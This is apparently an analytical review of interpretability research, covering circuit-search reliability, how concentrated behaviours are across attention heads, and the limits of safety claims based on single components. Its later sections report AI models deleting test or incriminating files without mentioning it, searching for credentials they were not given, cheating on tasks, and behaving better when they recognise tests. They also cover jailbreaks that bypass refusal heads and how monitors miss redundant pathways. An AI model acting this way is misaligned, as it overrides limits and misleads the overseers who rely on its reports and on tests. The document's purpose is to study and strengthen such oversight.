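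How much repeated searches agree also depends on the signal put on the dropped edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues reran ACDC, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When the dropped edges carried signals from a corrupted prompt, 174 of 608 edges (29%) appeared in every run. When they carried zeros, only 302 of 6,951 (4%) did, even though the zero-ablation circuits were about six times larger, which would make chance overlap more likely.

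Zero ablation also weakens the case for a strong core. In the three largest models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the circuits scored below 1% when zeros replaced the corrupted signals. The core is enough when the rest of the model still carries activations from a similar prompt, but this doesn't mean it can work by itself.

The task probably matters less than the method. Without the overlap penalty, Chen, Jin and colleagues found overlaps of 20–26% on grammar tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues found average overlaps of 54–84% between conditions on the "is" or "are" task. The tasks are similar, though not identical, which suggests that the method accounts for much of the difference.

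No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown. But the results suggest that the number of acceptable circuits depends heavily on what a circuit has to reproduce. Many sets of edges can favour one name over another, but fewer can match all the model's predictions.

Even the second study doesn't establish that a model has several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may meet the same standard, or the model may have several independent pathways. They found direct evidence for the first two. Testing the third would require removing several circuits from the intact model, separately and together.

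### Circuits that vary by prompt

The searches described so far average over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit difference on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, B does the reverse, and C adds 2.5 on every prompt. The average scores are 2, 2 and 2.5, so C ranks first even though it isn't the top component on any prompt.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They start with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit. For each attention head among them, they look for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would push the head's attention weight below a threshold. They then trace those signals back to the components that produced them, and repeat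 the process towards the input. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no activation patching.

The team used 3,000 indirect object prompts, with 15 wordings and two name orders. The repeated name comes second in the opening clause in one order ("Mary and John … John") and first in the other ("John and Mary … John"). When the team grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were, the groups differed mainly by name order in GPT-2 small and mainly by wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor cleanly separated the groups.

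Franco and colleagues represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. The two representative circuits they compare for GPT-2 small both contain name movers 9.9 and 10.0, but only one contains 9.6. A list of "the" name movers can therefore combine heads that don't all appear in every trace. Each representative is the circuit for a single prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that 9.6 matters for only one name order.

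Prompt differences may also explain part of the three-edge result. When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned all three edges, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixed task. When they searched each name order separately, they found working circuits without those edges. The edges may therefore be useful mainly because one small circuit has to handle both orders.

Different traces don't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. The groups were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the exact signals on each edge, and less clear when they compared only components or edges. Much of the variation may therefore be in the signals the same components send. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that Franco's study did not test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from another.

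### How to repeat a search

A researcher should rerun the search with new prompts and vary the method's arbitrary choices, such as the random start or the order in which it visits heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute. Their 75 main circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

The researcher should report how many runs each edge and component appeared in. They can then build a circuit from the edges that recur in most runs and test it at edge level, using both zeros and corrupted-prompt signals. Comparing the two results will show how much the circuit depends on the rest of the model. Overlap figures should be reported alongside the overlap expected by chance. If the researcher is comparing conditions, they should also report the overlap between repeated runs of the same condition.

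The next step is a transfer test, which runs the circuit from each condition on the other condition's prompts. If the two circuits overlap little but both pass, their difference in structure is poor evidence for separate mechanisms. The evidence is much stronger if each circuit works only on its own prompts, as in the two-rule models. These tests should measure the logit difference as well as accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same when the margin shrinks.

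To test whether a behaviour needs a particular head, the researcher can exclude that head and search again. If the search finds no working circuit of similar size, this supports the claim that the head is needed, although the search may have missed an alternative. If it finds a new circuit that works by itself, the researcher still has to remove the head from the intact model and check whether the new circuit's components maintain the behaviour.

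## Concentrated or spread out: results across tasks and models

How much of a behaviour a single component carries varies widely between studies. One way to compare them is to divide the damage from removing the top component alone by the damage from removing the whole group it belongs to:

top share = effect of removing the top component / effect of removing the group.

In the earlier examples with two components, the top share is 0 for OR, ½ for a sum and 1 for AND. A share near 1 can therefore mean either that one component produces nearly all of the behaviour or that the behaviour depends on every component. Removing only the second-ranked component distinguishes these cases, because it does nearly as much damage as removing the top one if the behaviour depends on every component, and little damage otherwise.

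### One question in five vision-language models

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, which gives the same task to five models that take both images and text, offers the fairest comparison. For example, a model sees a blue strawberry and has to ignore the picture and say from memory what colour strawberries usually are. The study identified a group of heads in each model that favour the remembered answer. It then zero-ablated these heads at the last token, together and one at a time, and counted how often the model switched to the colour in the picture.

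| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the group | Answers the group flips | Answers the top head flips | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 208 | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 61% |
| Qwen-VL 3B | 576 | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1,024 | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% | 35% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 672 | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 784 | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 14% |

The paper's own figure for PaliGemma 3B is 60.3%, probably because it counts only answers that the group also flips. At the other extreme, in Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers the group flipped were ones that no single head could flip.

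In both families with two sizes, the effect is more spread out across heads in the larger model. But PaliGemma 10B has more than three times as many heads as PaliGemma 3B, so each head is a smaller part of the model. Size and head count can't explain everything, since LLaVA-NeXT has the most heads and is about as large as Qwen-VL 7B, yet its top share is more than twice as high. Larger models also don't always depend less on single heads. On the indirect object task, Gupta and colleagues found that losing the same direct contribution did more damage in larger Pythia models.

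Counting flips also makes the models harder to compare, because losing the same contribution changes more answers in a model with small margins. Single-head ablations in this study lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even when the answer didn't change. The study also tested the models on different images, because it kept only those on which a given model could name both the usual colour and the pictured one. That left 73 images for Qwen-VL 3B and 212 for Qwen-VL 7B.

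Some answers can probably be flipped by removing any of several heads. In PaliGemma 3B, 64.7% of the answers that the group of eight heads flipped could also be flipped by at least one head on its own, and the top head alone accounts for 60.3%. The other seven heads therefore add only about 4 points, even though the second-ranked head alone flips 36.4% of all answers. The second-ranked head must mostly flip the same answers as the top head, presumably those with small margins.

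### Small groups of induction heads

The strongest claim of concentration concerns induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion to the study of attention rules described earlier, tested six models designed by other groups, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each test sequence contained a random token A followed by B, and later A again, after which the model should predict B. Removing groups of two to eleven heads lowered accuracy by 94–100% in every model.

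These percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the three largest models rarely succeeded even before any heads were removed. OLMo 1B predicted B in 20 of 2,000 sequences (1%). Removing its three induction heads left one correct prediction, but removing random heads from the same layers raised the number to 44. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 0%, and removing random heads lowered it to 1.3%, so most of the damage wasn't specific to induction heads. In Pythia 1B, where baseline accuracy was 4.05%, removing a larger random set of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36% over nine draws.

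Tests on ordinary web text provide better evidence. At positions where the next word had already appeared, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

Even in these small groups, no single head accounted for the whole effect. In Pythia 410M, removing one head halved accuracy, while removing all eleven reduced it to zero. That one head did not have the highest induction score, and it attended even more strongly to the first token of the text. In the 124-million-parameter model, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5–10 percentage points, compared with about 15 for removing the group of six that contained them.

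Accuracy can also drop to zero when the removed group does only part of the task. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads also reduced accuracy on the same test to between 0% and 0.3% in the three largest models. Both groups are necessary because the induction heads depend on input from the previous-token heads.

### The same model trained six times

Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, using the same architecture and task but different random seeds. The model read short stories, some of which contained a secret codeword that it had to recall later.

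In one run, accuracy depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing all four lowered it from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from that layer had almost no effect. Removing only the top head lowered accuracy to 59.6%, a top share of 36%. The losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 36.6 points, but removing them together lowers accuracy by 69.2 points. The heads may partly compensate for one another, or removing a single head may often be too small a change to alter the model's answers.

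In the other five runs, the heads Xu's method selected were in the last three of the model's eight layers. In one of these runs, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads that mattered in the other run lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that this model spreads the task over both groups. But the random comparison for this run used only late layers, so the damage from removing first-layer heads might not be specific to the task.

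The experiment shows that the architecture and task don't determine which heads a model will use. Even if a single recall head were decisive in one trained model, the finding would apply to that model alone.

### Reading, carrying and choosing

Within one model, some steps of a task can be concentrated and others spread out. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". They traced the answer through several small groups of the model's 1,152 heads. Sixteen heads match the word "star" to a panel, another 16 carry the panel's location to the position where the answer begins, and 32 "gaze heads" read the letter from that panel.

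The carrying step depends heavily on its 16 heads. When the team stopped them from reading the prompt's text, the model kept its correct answer only 7.8% of the time. Doing the same to 16 random heads from the same layers left 99.8% of answers unchanged.

The gaze heads are enough for the model to read the letter, but it can usually do so without them. When Gandikota and colleagues allowed only these heads and the position of the word "star" to attend to the image, the model was still right 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. But blocking only the gaze heads from attending to the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between "star" and the answer position had also picked up the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Testing only whether the gaze heads were enough would have missed the second route, and only removing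 them would have made them seem to hardly matter.

When several panels contain a star, the model has to list their letters, choosing the next panel each time. Gandikota and colleagues found no small group of heads that makes this choice. To find where it happens, they hid the next panel from all text tokens, starting at a given layer. If the model hasn't yet chosen by then, it skips to the following panel. It skipped 72.2% of the time when the hiding began at layer 20, 37.4% at layer 21 and only 2.8% at layer 25, so the choice forms gradually over these layers.

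Deciding whether to stop the list seems more concentrated. Patching a selected set of heads made the model continue a finished list every time and end an unfinished one 96.8% of the time. How spread out a choice is can therefore vary even within one model. The team's usual search starts by patching heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that compensate for one another when the model chooses the next panel.

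### Heads, layers and connections

A behaviour can look spread out across heads but concentrated in a few layers. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of questions.

None of its 448 heads alone lowered this rate by more than 8.8 points. The ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the summed effects of all the heads that favoured the name. On types of question that the team hadn't used to rank the heads, removing the top 20 lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 65.0%. Removing the top 40 lowered it to 40.6%, but accuracy on unaltered questions also fell, from 90.3% to 74.7%.

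The team then blocked one kind of connection, from the position where the model scores an option to that option's name. Blocking it in four middle layers cut the rate from 66.9% to 16.2% and left accuracy on unaltered questions at 90.0%. Blocking it in layer 16 alone produced about four fifths of that reduction. Many heads in these layers apparently read the name, each contributing a little, so a ranking of heads would not show how localised the behaviour is. Khan and colleagues had recorded their predictions in advance, and the one about how few heads would be involved was wrong.

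Edges can be even more misleading, because a few may be necessary while thousands are needed to reproduce the behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested whether models expect a person or a thing to come next. A person is more likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". In four models, replacing the signals on the 20 highest-ranked edges with those from the other sentence reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. No other set of 20 edges tested reduced it below 0.58.

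However, the circuits that reached 85% faithfulness contained 1,342 edges in GPT-2 small and 12,017 in Qwen 3 4B. Punzo and colleagues consider animacy less localised than the behaviours in earlier circuit studies. The prompts probably explain part of the contrast. The two sentences differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer. Replacing the signal on that edge makes the model process the wrong verb, whatever the later layers do with it. The first MLP layer also adds little directly to the final preference.

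The team searched for backup circuits after removing the 20 edges and found none with faithfulness above 0.06. This is only weak evidence against backups in later layers, because later components cannot recover the right verb if the only routes for it are blocked.

The size of the top component's lead also varied between models. When Punzo and colleagues summed the scores of each component's edges, the first MLP layer led by a wide margin in GPT-2 small but tied with another MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B.

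### Tests that can't settle the question

Keeping only a few heads can make a model fail even if the behaviour isn't spread out across many heads. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) froze six layers of Gemma 4 31B and trained a small interface around them to copy bits, add binary numbers and do two other pattern tasks. Four of the 192 heads stood out both on these tasks and in an English copying test. Keeping only those four gave error rates of 0.48 to 0.50, and guessing gives 0.50. Keeping four random heads did no better, which isn't surprising with 98% of the heads removed.

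The reverse test, removing only the four heads, is more informative. It raised the error on copying from 0.22 to 0.43, about three quarters of the way to guessing. Two of the other tasks gave similar results. On the remaining task, recalling associated items, the error rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. In a separate test, removing just one of the four heads raised the copying error by 0.244, slightly more than removing all four did here. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a newly trained interface can rely on different heads, but they suggest that copying is fairly concentrated. Bektursun describes the circuits for all these tasks as distributed, which fits the recall task much better than the others.

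Bektursun also used a single layer of Gemma to control a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. Zeroing head 28 cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, but zeroing any of three other heads in the 32-head layer cut it slightly more. The four largest effects were within two of the 30 attempts of each other, and zeroing a head lowered the rate by 25.9 points on average. Testing only head 28 would have made it look decisive. This result resembles the AND case, in which several components each have a share near 1. Also, because only one layer of the language model was in use, no later attention layers could compensate.

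Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports the most extreme case. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation. Kendiukhov then masked the top 50 and tested how well the model's attention predicted which genes would change when an experiment suppressed another gene. The score fell only from 0.704 to 0.701, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Masking 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697.

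Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy spread across the network, but the heads were ranked by attention rather than by their effect on the score. The baseline of 0.704 also matches the score the paper reports for the attention weights in layer 13. If the test measures those weights, removing later components can't change the result, and removing all 18 heads in layer 14 did leave the score at exactly 0.704. There was also little for any head to contribute, since ranking genes by how much their activity varies scored 0.881.

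### Which comparisons are fair

The table gives the effect of a group and, where the study measured it, of its top component alone.

| Model and task | Group removed or blocked | Effect of the group | Top component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B, usual colours | 8 heads | 95.9% of answers flip | 58.7% flip |
| Qwen-VL 7B, usual colours | 21 heads | 68.4% of answers flip | 9.4% flip |
| Pythia 410M, induction | 11 heads | Accuracy 3.7% → 0% | About half of accuracy lost |
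| 51M model, codeword recall | 4 heads | Accuracy 84.3% → 15.1% | 84.3% → 59.6% |
| Laya, following misplaced names | 40 heads | Rate 75.0% → 40.6% | 75.0% → 70.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, copying bits | 4 heads | Error 0.22 → 0.43 | Error up by 0.244 (separate test) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, carrying a location | 16 heads | 7.8% of answers unchanged | Not reported |
| Four models, animacy | 20 edges | Faithfulness 0.014–0.056 | Not reported |
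| Geneformer, gene effects | 50 heads | Score 0.704 → 0.701 | Not reported |

Most of these rows can't be compared fairly. Removing 20 edges differs from removing 20 heads, and a drop in accuracy from 3.7% to zero differs from flipping 96% of initially correct answers. PaliGemma 3B and Qwen-VL 7B were tested on the same task, but they differ in size, family, head count and test images, so their results show how widely concentration can vary but not why.

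Comparisons within a single study isolate causes better than comparisons across studies. Xu's training runs differ only in random seed, although the ablations came from different points in training. Gandikota and colleagues compare steps of a task within one model, and Khan and colleagues compare heads against connections for one behaviour. These results show that the training run, the step of the task and the type of unit (head or connection) can each affect how concentrated a behaviour looks. Evidence about the effect of the task itself is weaker, because studies of different tasks usually also use different models and measures.

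The published cases may also overrepresent concentrated results, because researchers tend to pick behaviours they expect to trace to a few components, and searches that score components one at a time find strong individual effects more easily than redundant ones. Counting flipped answers can have the opposite effect by hiding individual contributions, as it may have done in Qwen-VL 7B and in Yavuz's neuron experiments.

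A better comparison would give several models the same prompts and mainly measure the change in margin. On prompts not used to choose the components, the researcher would separately remove each model's top component, second-ranked component and whole group, then divide each of the first two effects by the third. Repeating this with several training runs of each model would show whether a difference comes from the architecture or just the particular run.

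## What safety claims based on one component can and cannot support

Suppose a researcher scores every component of a model for its effect on a harmful behaviour, such as lying to users, and component A comes first. The researcher might then make any of four claims:

- Necessity: A produces the behaviour, which would not occur without it.
- Monitoring: watching A will reveal when the behaviour occurs.
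- Repair: disabling A will stop the behaviour without damaging the rest of the model.
- Absence: if a search like this finds no such component, the model doesn't have the behaviour.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a second component, B, can undermine one claim and leave another intact:

| How the behaviour arises | Result of disabling A | Result of watching A |
|---|---|---|
| Only through A | The behaviour stops | Catches every case |
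| A and B are always active together, and either is enough | The behaviour continues | Catches every case |
| Through A, with B taking over if A is disabled | The behaviour continues | Catches every case until someone disables A |
| Through A on some inputs and B on others | Only A's cases stop | Misses B's cases |

If components A and B can each produce a behaviour and are always active together, monitoring A will reliably detect the behaviour, but disabling A won't stop it because B takes over. Disabling A also removes the signal that developers were using to detect the behaviour.

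Monitoring only component A fails when the behaviour can occur without it. Suppose A is active in 80% of the cases where the behaviour occurs, and a monitor on A catches 95% of those and none of the rest. The monitor then catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all cases, but researchers who tested it only on cases in which A was active would report 95%.

### Safety that depends on a few heads

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have looked for the components responsible. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced a score for each head's contribution to safety and reported that a single head could have a significant effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found that safety is concentrated in a small subset of heads, and that successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round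 a model's refusals) often bypass or suppress those heads.

If interfering with a few heads greatly weakens refusals on a set of prompts, that is fairly good evidence that the model needs those heads to refuse those prompts. Backups and self-repair usually make a component look less important than it is, but here nothing else in the model fully replaced the heads. Researchers need to make the usual comparison with random heads from the same layers, and also check that the model still handles harmless requests normally, because a badly damaged model might stop refusing simply because it no longer works properly.

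A large effect from a few heads doesn't show that the other heads play no part in safety. The 2025 study chose its heads using a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. If the model also represents refusal in other ways, heads that support those other representations would rank too low.

The 2024 study found that models fine-tuned from the same base model have overlapping safety heads. We would expect this because the models start from the same weights, so the overlap gives little reason to think a separately trained model would have the same heads. When Xu trained one small model six times from different random seeds, the runs relied on different heads for the same task.

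*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes training models to spread safety over more heads, which would make it harder for a jailbreak to succeed by bypassing a few. This redundancy is desirable, but it would also lower each head's ablation score. Someone who ranked heads one at a time might find no important safety heads in the safer model and wrongly conclude that its safeguards were weaker.

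### One refusal direction or several

A direction in the residual stream is a pattern across the stream's numbers that many components can write to and read from. Although a direction isn't a component, researchers who single one out face the same problems as those who single out a component. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether one direction is enough to describe the behaviour. Instead of a single vector, it searched for a cone, which contains every combination

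λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero,

where the vectors v₁ to vₖ are at right angles to one another. For each cone, the study sampled 256 directions and measured how well each one controlled refusal. It found effective cones of up to five dimensions across all the models it tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

This result is consistent with the claim that one direction can control refusal, but not with the stronger claim that refusal consists of that direction. A monitor on a single direction might miss requests that the model represents mainly along another. Refusal is still highly localised, in the sense that five directions are very few in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

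Interfering with any one direction in a cone is enough to change the behaviour, so the directions, like Yavuz's separate groups of neurons, are not backups for one another. The study found its cones by searching for directions that change the behaviour when a researcher intervenes on them, which does not show whether the model uses all of them on ordinary prompts.

### Finding the place to intervene

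Earlier research on how models store facts showed the same gap between locating something and controlling it. Researchers located the part of a model that seemed to store a fact, edited the model there, and treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. In one case, they amplified or suppressed "knowledge neurons" and checked whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

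Hase and colleagues examined this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They pointed out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen component is necessary, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where localisation is stronger. They also found that edits could succeed in layers other than those localisation had picked out. Information passes through many layers on its way to the output, so if a fact enters the residual stream at layer 5 and the model uses it at layer 20, an edit at layer 12 can override it even though layer 12 never stored it.

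The best place to intervene on a harmful behaviour may not be where the model represents the harmful act. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) includes a study of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, in an earlier version of the model. The researchers derived vectors for character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". None of these vectors represents deleting a file, but strengthening them made destructive actions less common, because the model more often stopped to reason first.

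A repair that works can still mislead researchers about what a feature does. A feature the team labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active in a session in which the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. When the team suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model often called the task unsafe and refused. Both changes reduced the searching. A researcher who tried only suppression would probably conclude that the feature causes the misconduct and should stay off, but keeping it off could remove a warning signal that leads to refusals elsewhere.

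The team also found that a feature's causal effect often changed during the later stages of training. They found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. A repair that works on one version of a model therefore needs testing again on the next.

### Signals that are easy to read but hard to remove

Jain and colleagues found that they could detect styles of sycophancy in a model's activations far more easily than they could remove them. They prompted the model to agree in three styles: preserving harmony, winning approval and avoiding conflict. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to tell the styles apart. From layer 14 onwards, the probes identified the style every time, while a language model that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. Yet removing the directions that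 carried the styles changed the output less than 7% as much as zeroing the whole layer did.

Zeroing a layer disrupts far more than sycophancy, so the result doesn't mean that 93% of the sycophancy survived. The team also removed the directions at only one layer and one token position, which left the information available elsewhere. Still, adding the directions for the approval-seeking style to a neutral run recovered 98% of that style's effect, so they are enough to produce most of it, even though the model can also produce it without them.

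The approval-seeking style was the easiest to locate in the residual stream, with the most compact set of directions, but it had no dedicated heads. The harmony style had 26 heads whose removal affected it more than the other two styles. A compact signal is therefore poor evidence that a small set of components produces it.

The probes' perfect score also came from an easy test, since each style had its own system prompt. On scenarios without those prompts, newly trained probes reached 96.7%. Probes trained in one setting and tested in the other reached only 81.7% at layer 22, after the team corrected for a consistent difference between the settings. This drop matters for monitoring, even though redundancy did not cause it, because developers would usually have to train a monitor on artificial examples and use it on natural ones.

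Choosing the best probe inflates its score, just as choosing the top head does. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. It trained probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers and, for each dataset, kept the probe that scored best on one benchmark.

The study also compared its probes with random ones and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. The second comparison matters because tests and ordinary conversations often differ in length and format, so a probe might detect those differences rather than whether the model recognises a test.

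Using two monitors can expose problems that neither reveals alone. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared a probe for test awareness with an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into short written descriptions, and the two agreed only weakly. The verbaliser did find far less awareness in real use than in tests. It flagged seven of about 2,700 turns in internal coding sessions, while 7.6% of turns in the simulated audits showed awareness, counting both the verbaliser's findings and the model's open statements. That difference suggests that the verbaliser seldom raises false alarms in ordinary coding work, but it doesn't show how often the verbaliser misses awareness, because nobody knows the true number of cases.

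### Suppressing awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will be misleading. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described an attempt to measure this by suppressing internal signs of that recognition. The team selected 14 vectors from three sources:

- Four were SAE features for suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. All four had ranked among the ten features whose activity rose most during later training on at least one misalignment test.
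- Six were features found by less systematic methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned being tested.
- Four came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.

The main test used 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. The unaltered model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often. The misbehaviour rate rose to 8–9% at most, and for most vectors it was either 0% or 1–5%. As a control, the team suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misbehaviour.

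The controls are good evidence that the results don't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. They match the ten chosen features more closely than they match the four vectors from contrasting prompts, whose lengths the team had not standardised. The 8–9% figure is probably a little too high because it is the largest of 14 results. The team also adjusted the suppression strength to get large effects without making the output incoherent.

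The experiment supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Because suppression had small effects in some scenarios and none in a set about financial crime, Anthropic also concluded that this recognition isn't the only reason for the good behaviour.

Redundancy weakens the second conclusion much more than the first. The team suppressed one vector at a time, so the model could still have recognised a test by other means. In an earlier version of the model, suppressing almost any of the vectors stopped it from mentioning tests at all. Misbehaviour also rose more than in the final version, in some cases above the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to tests. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that later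 training gave the model more ways to recognise a test, which would make suppressing any one of them less effective.

Suppressing several vectors together would be a better test, but it would need equally strong controls and would be more likely to damage the model's reasoning. Suppressing even one vector may do this. In one such run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that suppression might have made the model reason less well, in which case the experiment would overstate the effect of test awareness.

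The team also checked whether the first four features predicted behaviour when nobody interfered with them. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention testing, the features only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. Suppressing one of these features can change behaviour, but monitoring them would be a poor way to detect misbehaviour, which is the reverse of the sycophancy result.

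Anthropic has continued to use the method, running a similar test on Claude Opus 4.5 and including another in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For Mythos Preview, it used better-matched controls. It built three vectors from pairs of prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. The control vectors came from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the test-related vectors modestly increased cooperation with harmful requests but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. This experiment used an early version of the model, so the results may not hold exactly for the final one.

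Changing the prompt avoids the need to choose a feature. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% and 53%). The added sentence can act through every pathway in the model, so an internal backup can't hide its effect. But the comparison measures how the model responds to being told about a test, which may differ from how it responds when it suspects one without saying so. The author calls the result very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

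Detecting that a model is aware of being tested also doesn't show how much that awareness affects its behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema criticises the later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for offering little or no estimate of that effect. According to the card, internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But judging that a readout shows such a link doesn't test whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

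### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is useful evidence only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour, and d the chance that the search finds it if it exists. If the search never raises false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose that, before the search, the probability that a model contains the mechanism is 20%. If the search has a 90% chance of finding the mechanism when it exists, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 2%. If the chance is 30%, finding nothing lowers it only to 15%. If two pathways can each produce the whole behaviour and the search removes one component at a time, the chance of finding the mechanism is close to zero, and the probability that it exists stays near 20%.

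The Mythos Preview card describes a search that probably missed something. The model had to fix failing tests without modifying any test files, but it deleted one and didn't mention this in its final report. Anthropic's activation verbaliser produced descriptions such as "grading will check this" and indicated reasoning about a grader on about 10% of tokens. The team found no SAE feature for thinking about graders, but they suspected their SAE was too limited to have learned one and trusted the verbaliser. The verbaliser could be wrong too, but the prompt had told the model that passing the tests would earn most of its reward, so it would not be surprising if the model thought about grading. If the team had used only the SAE, they might have concluded that it didn't.

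The choice of transcripts can limit a search for misconduct as much as the choice of tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a search that used written readouts of the model's activations. It found cases in which the model knowingly made things up or broke rules, but none that Anthropic considered a sign of significant misalignment. At least one readout was easy to verify. The model claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", and the readout described the experiment as invented, which fits the fact that the model had no way to run code. But the search covered transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so it is weak evidence about misconduct that those monitors would miss.

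Researchers can estimate d by training a model to have a known harmful behaviour and checking whether their search finds it. At least some of these trial models should have more than one pathway for the behaviour. Otherwise the test will overestimate how well the search handles redundancy.

Observing no misbehaviour is also limited evidence that a model is safe. A model that misbehaves in 3% of cases will still get through 100 independent tests without misbehaving about 5% of the time, so zero failures in 100 scenarios don't rule out a 3% rate. The true rate in ordinary use could be higher if the scenarios are unrepresentative or the model recognises them as tests.

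### Why partial results are still useful

Finding only part of a mechanism can still guide safety work. If a model's refusals depend mostly on a few heads, developers know that its safeguards are fragile and can try to spread them across more components, even without a complete account of refusal. Similarly, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment probably didn't suppress all of the model's test awareness, but it showed that test results can depend on that awareness.

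A monitor that misses some cases can still be worth using. If two monitors each miss 30% of cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. But two monitors that read the same signal may miss the same cases, so it is better to combine monitors that work differently. A repair that halves the rate of a harmful behaviour is also worthwhile if developers describe it as a reduction and keep other safeguards in place.

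### Wording that matches the evidence

Claims about safety should name the model version and the kind of input tested, since effects can change with both. Within those limits, different kinds of evidence justify different statements:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A has the highest score | "A is the strongest candidate on this measure." |
| Ablating A reduces the behaviour on new prompts, and ablating comparable random components doesn't | "The model depends partly on A for this behaviour." |
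| Ablating A changes little | "The model can produce this behaviour without A's normal contribution." |
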